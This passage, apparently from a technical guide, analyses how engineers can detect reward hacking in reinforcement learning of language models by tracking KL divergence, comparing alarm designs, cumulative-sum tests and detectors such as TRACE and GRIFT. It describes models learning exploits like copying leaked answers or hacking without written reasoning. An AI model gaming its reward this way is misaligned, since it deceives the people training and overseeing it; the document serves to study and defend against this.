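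Another possible source of trouble, shown in the last row of the table, is a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. In *LEGO-RL*, their agreement dropped below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the engineers stopped the run. *LEGO-RL* does not establish whether the mismatch helped cause the collapse or only reflected how far the policy had moved.

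Verma measured how large such mismatches can become. Engineers often generate responses with a compressed copy of the policy, which needs less memory because it stores numbers in fewer bits. One form of compression produced a KL of 7.61 between the uncompressed policy and its compressed copy, which disagreed on about 40% of tokens. Another form produced a KL of only 0.0055. None of this divergence comes from learning, but k1 and k3 assume that the samples come from the policy being trained, so switching to a compressed copy mid-run could also make the logged KL from the reference jump.

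A high learning rate is a more ordinary explanation. Verma used a rate of 1e-5 in the SWE-bench run that collapsed, 10 to 20 times the 5e-7 to 1e-6 that Verma recommends for this model. While the quadratic approximation holds, KL at a given step grows with the square of the learning rate. The higher rate would therefore produce 100 to 400 times as much KL by the same step, even with the same reward and task.

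Roitman adds that a single batch with extreme advantages can move the policy a long way in one update, and suggests limiting the size of the gradient to prevent this. Such a batch should raise KL growth more briefly than a typical exploit does. If KL goes from 2.0 to 2.1, then 3.0, then 3.1 nats, its growth rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and immediately returns to 0.1, whereas in the two-way model growth stays high for dozens of steps. The distinction is less reliable in practice, because optimisers such as Adam carry the effect of one batch across several updates, and some exploits spread within a few steps.

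Roitman's list of causes consists of rules of thumb, with no runs to show how often each cause occurs. The suggested fixes, dividing the learning rate by 2 to 5 if it is too high and raising β if the policy is hacking, are also rules of thumb without supporting runs. Both changes slow KL growth whatever its cause, so a flatter curve after raising β doesn't show whether the policy was hacking.

KL summed over tokens rises as a policy's responses get longer, and this rise stops when they reach the maximum length. Responses that hit the limit may lose their final answer, and with it their reward, which can suddenly change what the policy learns. Verma's search agent ran into this problem at step 1302. Raising the limit to fix this can make the summed KL start to rise again.

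Finally, very small KL values can depend on arithmetic precision. Verma found a case in which calculating KL with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed the result enough to reverse a decision. This is unlikely to matter at several nats per response, but it could create a false acceleration or hide a real one in the first steps of a run, when KL is still close to zero.

### Detecting hacking from the distance to a trusted policy

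The closest thing to a scored test is older and doesn't involve language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose work on phase transitions Gao and colleagues cited, proposed a detection task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and has to decide whether the unknown policy is hacking its reward. Their simple detectors compared the two policies' action probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Both measures are related to KL but give the same result when the two policies are swapped.

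Each detector's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hacking policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Distance from a trusted policy was therefore an unreliable sign of hacking, even though the trusted policy in this test was known to behave well. Engineers usually can't be sure of that for a reference model.

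The result is evidence against alarms based on the KL level. It is much weaker evidence about alarms based on KL growth, because the detectors compared policies only after training, without data on how each one had changed along the way. A policy that drifts steadily for a thousand steps can end up as far from a trusted policy as one that adopts an exploit within fifty.

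## Building an alarm from the KL curve

The open-source Python library rlwatch already includes a KL alarm. It watches the metrics of GRPO and PPO runs and sends a message through Slack, Discord or email when one of them looks wrong. At each step, its KL detector computes the mean and standard deviation of the KL level over the last 100 steps, according to the help page *KL divergence explosion*. The detector sends a warning if the current KL is more than 3 standard deviations above that mean, and a critical alert if it is more than 4.5 above. It ignores the first 20 steps of a run.

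### What rlwatch's score responds to

Suppose KL grows smoothly, in proportion to t^k, from the start of the window. Rescale the window so that its length and the final KL both equal 1. KL is then x^k, with x running from 0 to 1. Its mean is 1/(k+1) and its mean square is 1/(2k+1), so its standard deviation is k / ((k+1)√(2k+1)). The final value lies k/(k+1) above the mean. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives

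score at the end of the window = √(2k+1).

Linear growth scores 1.7 and quadratic growth scores 2.2. Only growth steeper than t⁴ scores above 3, and a critical alert requires growth steeper than about t^9.6. The score doesn't depend on the speed of growth or the length of the window, so a run whose KL climbs ten times as fast gets the same score.

The steady run from the earlier examples, where KL is 0.0001 t², scores 1.9 at step 200. Suppose an exploit then starts to spread from 1% of responses, and its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step as in the two-way model. Without noise, the score peaks at about 2.6, when roughly 60% of responses use the exploit, so rlwatch would send no warning. It does better in a run whose KL has levelled off. With noise of 0.1 nats per step around a flat line, the same exploit reaches a score of 3 when just under a fifth of responses use it.

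rlwatch also offers a frozen baseline, which keeps the mean and standard deviation from the first full window. The documentation recommends it for slow drift, which a rolling baseline silently follows. But under quadratic growth, a baseline frozen at step 100 produces a warning at step 111 and a critical alert at step 130, however slow the run. Linear growth only delays these to steps 137 and 180.

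rlwatch's default baselines seem inconsistent. Its *Gradient norm spike* page explains that gradient norms get a frozen baseline because they grow in most healthy runs. KL also grows in healthy runs, but it gets a rolling baseline. The page says this is because KL is noisy from step to step, while rlwatch's *Detectors* cites backwards compatibility. Neither baseline tests for acceleration, because both compare KL with a constant rather than with its own trend.

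The code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) logs a value named "kl/acceleration" that actually measures growth. The value is the mean of the newer half of a 50-value window minus the mean of the older half. If KL grows by a constant 0.1 nats per step, it is 2.5, although the acceleration is zero. The code also appends every KL metric it finds to one list, so with Hugging Face's PPO trainer it would mix the KL level with the update KL.

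### How much the noise hides

Subtracting neighbouring KL values gives a far too noisy estimate of acceleration. If each KL measurement has an independent error of 0.1 nats, an acceleration calculated from three consecutive steps has an error of 0.1 × √6 = 0.24 nats per step², while the ordinary acceleration in the steady run is 0.0002 nats per step².

Fitting a curve over many steps is much more precise. For a quadratic fitted to n consecutive values, each with error σ, the standard errors are approximately

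growth rate (mid-window): σ √(12/n³)

acceleration: σ √(720/n⁵).

| Window (steps) | Error in growth rate (nats per step) | Error in acceleration (nats per step²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0028 | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 0.0010 | 0.00015 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |

A 50-step fit can barely distinguish the ordinary acceleration of 0.0002 from zero. An exploit with a reference probability of 0.01, whose log-odds rise by 0.05 per step, adds at most 0.0013 to the acceleration. Although this is much larger than the ordinary value, the fit lags behind the increase because it averages over its whole window. On average, its estimate passes three standard errors above the ordinary value when 20% of responses use the exploit, 28 steps before half of them do.

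An error of 0.1 nats isn't especially pessimistic, since an engineer would get it from 256 responses whose log-probability ratios (policy to reference) have a standard deviation of 1.6 nats. Measuring only every fifth step would multiply the errors in the table by about √5.

### A cumulative-sum test on √KL

KL's normal acceleration differs from run to run, so a fixed threshold on it will not transfer. √KL avoids this problem because it grows in a straight line under steady drift, whatever the speed, and an exploit bends the line upwards. If the learning rate follows a schedule, the engineer should plot √KL against the cumulative learning rate instead of the step number, because the schedule would otherwise bend the line too.

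A cumulative-sum test looks for a bend by adding up small deviations in the same direction:

1. Fit a straight line to √KL over 100 steps that look normal.
2. At each new step, extend the line and square it to get the expected KL. Subtract this from the measured KL.
3. Divide the difference by the usual noise in KL. Call the result x.
4. Update the running sum C, which starts at zero: C ← max(0, C + x − k). The slack k is a small amount that the test forgives at every step.
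5. Raise the alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The last step at which C was zero is the estimated start of the bend.

With k = 1 and h = 4, if five successive values of x are 0.4, 1.5, 2.1, 1.8 and 3.0, then C is 0, 0.5, 1.6, 2.4 and 4.4. The alarm goes off at the fifth step, when C exceeds h, even though no single value of x would have looked unusual. The bend is estimated to begin just after the first step, the last step at which C was 0.

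E. S. Page published the test in 1954. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the entropy of each token and uses the same last-zero rule to find where an attack begins inside a prompt. Its main experiments set the slack k to zero and choose h from labelled examples. Zero slack would be risky for KL because small errors in the fitted line would keep adding up.

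Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of steps until an alarm as

( e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1 ) / (2Δ²), with Δ = (mean of x) − k and b = h + 1.166.

The table applies it to the steady run, with k = 1 and noise of 0.1 nats. The exploit starts at step 200, and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per step. The last column is calculated without noise.

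| Threshold h | Steps between false alarms, exact line | Steps between false alarms, line 0.06 nats too low | Share of responses that exploit at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280 | 30 | 11% |
| 4 | 15,000 | 180 | 12% |
| 6 | 840,000 | 940 | 13% |

The alarm at h = 4 comes 52 steps after the exploit begins to spread and 40 steps before the exploit appears in half of all responses. At h = 6, the alarm comes only two steps later, because by then the exploit is adding KL quickly.

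The fitted line matters far more than the threshold. A line fitted to steps 100 to 200 has a standard error of about 0.06 nats when extended to step 250, so the third column shows a case that could easily arise by chance. Refitting about every 50 steps keeps this error down, but it also lets a slow exploit become part of the line, the same weakness that rlwatch documents in its own rolling baseline.

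These figures assume independent, normally distributed noise, and the test will perform worse on real logs. An engineer should therefore run it on logs of earlier clean runs with the same settings and raise h until it produces no alarms. Verma similarly advises setting every threshold before the run and acting when the metric crosses it. Measuring the delay requires runs with a planted exploit, such as the CHERRL runs of Wang and colleagues. The engineer can report the delay from both the start and the end of each run's onset range.

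### What to measure

The alarm has to measure KL itself, against a frozen copy of the starting model, because the training run may replace its reference model or not log KL at all. For example, Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs KL only when β is above zero, as von Csefalvay notes in the third part of *The post-training instrument cluster* (2026).

The alarm must also use the same prompts for every measurement. If the average KL per response varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats, a new batch of 64 prompts adds an error of 2/√64 = 0.25 nats, more than twice the noise assumed above. Using a fixed set removes this error. The set should include every type of task in the training data, including those whose tests might have loopholes, because an exploit that works on none of the prompts will not bend the curve. The responses must be sampled from the current policy at each measurement,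 since reusing old ones biases the estimate.

The best estimator of the mean is the exact sum over the vocabulary at each position. Because a monitor needs no gradients, computing this sum is practical on a few hundred responses. Among the sampled estimates, k3 can spike because of one rare token, and k1 can average below zero early in a run, which leaves it with no real square root.

Response length and adaptive controllers both distort the KL curve, so the log should include KL per response and per token, as well as β if the run uses a controller.

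Upper percentiles of the per-response log-ratio can show an exploit more clearly than the mean, which dilutes the signal from a small share of responses. Suppose 10% of responses use an exploit, up from 1% at the start, and log-ratios otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.6 nats. With 256 responses, the mean rises by 0.14 nats against noise of 0.1, while the 95th percentile rises by about 0.5 nats against noise of 0.2. This requires log-ratios of the sampled responses. Sums of the exact per-token KL don't work, because a response that reaches the point where the exploit could begin picks up the full divergence there even if it doesn't exploit.

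In Microsoft's agents, the tails grew while the mean stayed stable. Microsoft also compared the whole distribution in early, middle and late windows, and recommends looking for a right tail that stretches over time rather than a percentile that crosses a fixed threshold.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

First, the engineer saves a checkpoint and compares responses to the fixed prompts from before and after the estimated bend. Reading the responses with the highest log-ratios first should reveal more exploits than reading at random. When 12% of responses are exploits, 20 random responses contain two or three on average, while the 20 with the highest log-ratios out of 256 should contain about 13, under the same assumptions as before.

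The alarm needs a second signal because KL alone may look the same with and without hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) plotted the KL term for a hacking and a non-hacking model trained on the same mathematics problems. The KL term rose in parallel in both, and they concluded that it did not indicate hacking. This is the most direct published evidence against the alarm, but it is one visual comparison and did not test growth rates around the onset of hacking. The loophole was that the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, and a model may be able to copy a number from its prompt without moving far from its reference model.

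*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* supports the same conclusion. It used effective sample size to check how far each trained policy had moved from the policy that produced the logs. The check failed for every confirmed hacker, at 0.00, but also for the best honest improver, at 0.03. In a comparison of hackers with honest policies that had moved about as far, none of six diagnostics was specific to hacking.

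TRACE, proposed by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, measures how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. It cuts off the written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and averages the reward over a few sampled answers. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. A model that copies a leaked answer earns the reward with almost none of its reasoning kept and scores near 1, while one that has to work the problem out scores low. TRACE flags a response that scores above the starting model's average.

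*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internals instead. Its method, GRIFT, calculates how the weights would have to change to make a given response more likely, using small add-on matrices in five layers, and compresses the result to a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. It then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and an expert reads 16 responses from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model took the expert's place.

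They compared GRIFT with TRACE and with a language model that reads the reasoning for signs of cheating. The table gives approximate F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of hacks a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early in training | 75 (step 10) | at most 53 | at most 43 |
| Programming | 80 | 60 | 10 |
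| Logic puzzles | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Most responses are still honest just after a KL alarm, so GRIFT's lead early in training matters most. In the mathematics runs, GRIFT worked before hacking became dominant at around step 20. Its score fell once more than 90% of responses hacked, because its clustering is biased toward groups of similar size. TRACE does well late in training. In its original mathematics experiments, it approached an F1 of 100 as hacking spread, while the model reading the reasoning levelled off near 70.

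Both methods have limitations. TRACE needs written reasoning, and one small model in the programming experiments learned to hack without writing any. TRACE also loses sensitivity if the starting model already hacks. GRIFT depends on its expert's judgment. At one programming checkpoint, the expert labeled every response it read from the better cluster as honest, but a test that swapped the leaked solution for a wrong one confirmed only 59% as honest. The expert still picked the right cluster. GRIFT also took an average of 2.8 minutes per response, or about three hours for 64 responses, so it makes more sense as a follow-up than as a check at every step.

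Some other checks suit particular runs. If the reward comes from a learned reward model, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes counting the responses whose internal representations in the reward model are outliers compared with those of responses from the model before reinforcement learning. Engineers can also check for the shift in update directions that Deng and colleagues found in hacking runs, although this shift is no more tied to the true reward than KL is. The similarity in update direction between steps 20 and 80 was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run. If engineers can already describe an exploit, they can estimate its probability as EleutherAI did, using importance sampling, which draws examples from a source where the exploit is common and reweights them. EleutherAI's estimates were poor early in training but did predict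 when a model was on track to learn the exploit.

### Why raising β should not come first

rlwatch's *Playbook* lists four responses to a KL alert. Doubling or tripling the KL penalty comes first, and reading the responses comes last. For its separate reward-hacking alert, the same page puts reading first and warns against merely lowering the learning rate, because "a slower-moving policy will still converge on the exploit". That warning applies equally to a KL alert caused by hacking.

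Raising β can bring KL down to a normal-looking level while the exploit spreads. Take the earlier controller example, in which β is 0.29, ordinary learning accounts for 5.9 nats, and the exploit earns two extra points of reward. The alarm goes off when 12% of responses use the exploit and KL is 6.1 nats. The engineer doubles β to 0.58 and leaves it there. At the new optimum, KL is only 2.1 nats, but 24% of responses use the exploit, and the genuine gain in reward has halved from 3.4 to 1.7. The higher penalty reversed ordinary learning faster than it discouraged the exploit, because the exploit earns a large reward for each nat of KL it adds.

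A large enough increase in β does work. Tripling it would hold the exploit to about 9% of responses but would also lose two thirds of the genuine gain. That may be a reasonable emergency measure if nobody can inspect the run for several hours. The engineer should then record the step at which β changed and restart the cumulative sum with a new line, since the old line no longer applies.

If the responses do show an exploit, the lasting fix is to correct the reward and resume from a checkpoint before the bend. If training resumes with the same reward, the policy may learn the same exploit again.

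When the reward is hard to fix, filtering the model's responses is an alternative. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped runs before hacking became dominant, sampled responses that earned the reward, removed those GRIFT flagged, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy on mathematics rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 5.7% when training continued and 48.4% for a model trained without the loophole. On programming it rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, while fine-tuning on a random selection of rewarded responses lowered it to 15.9%.
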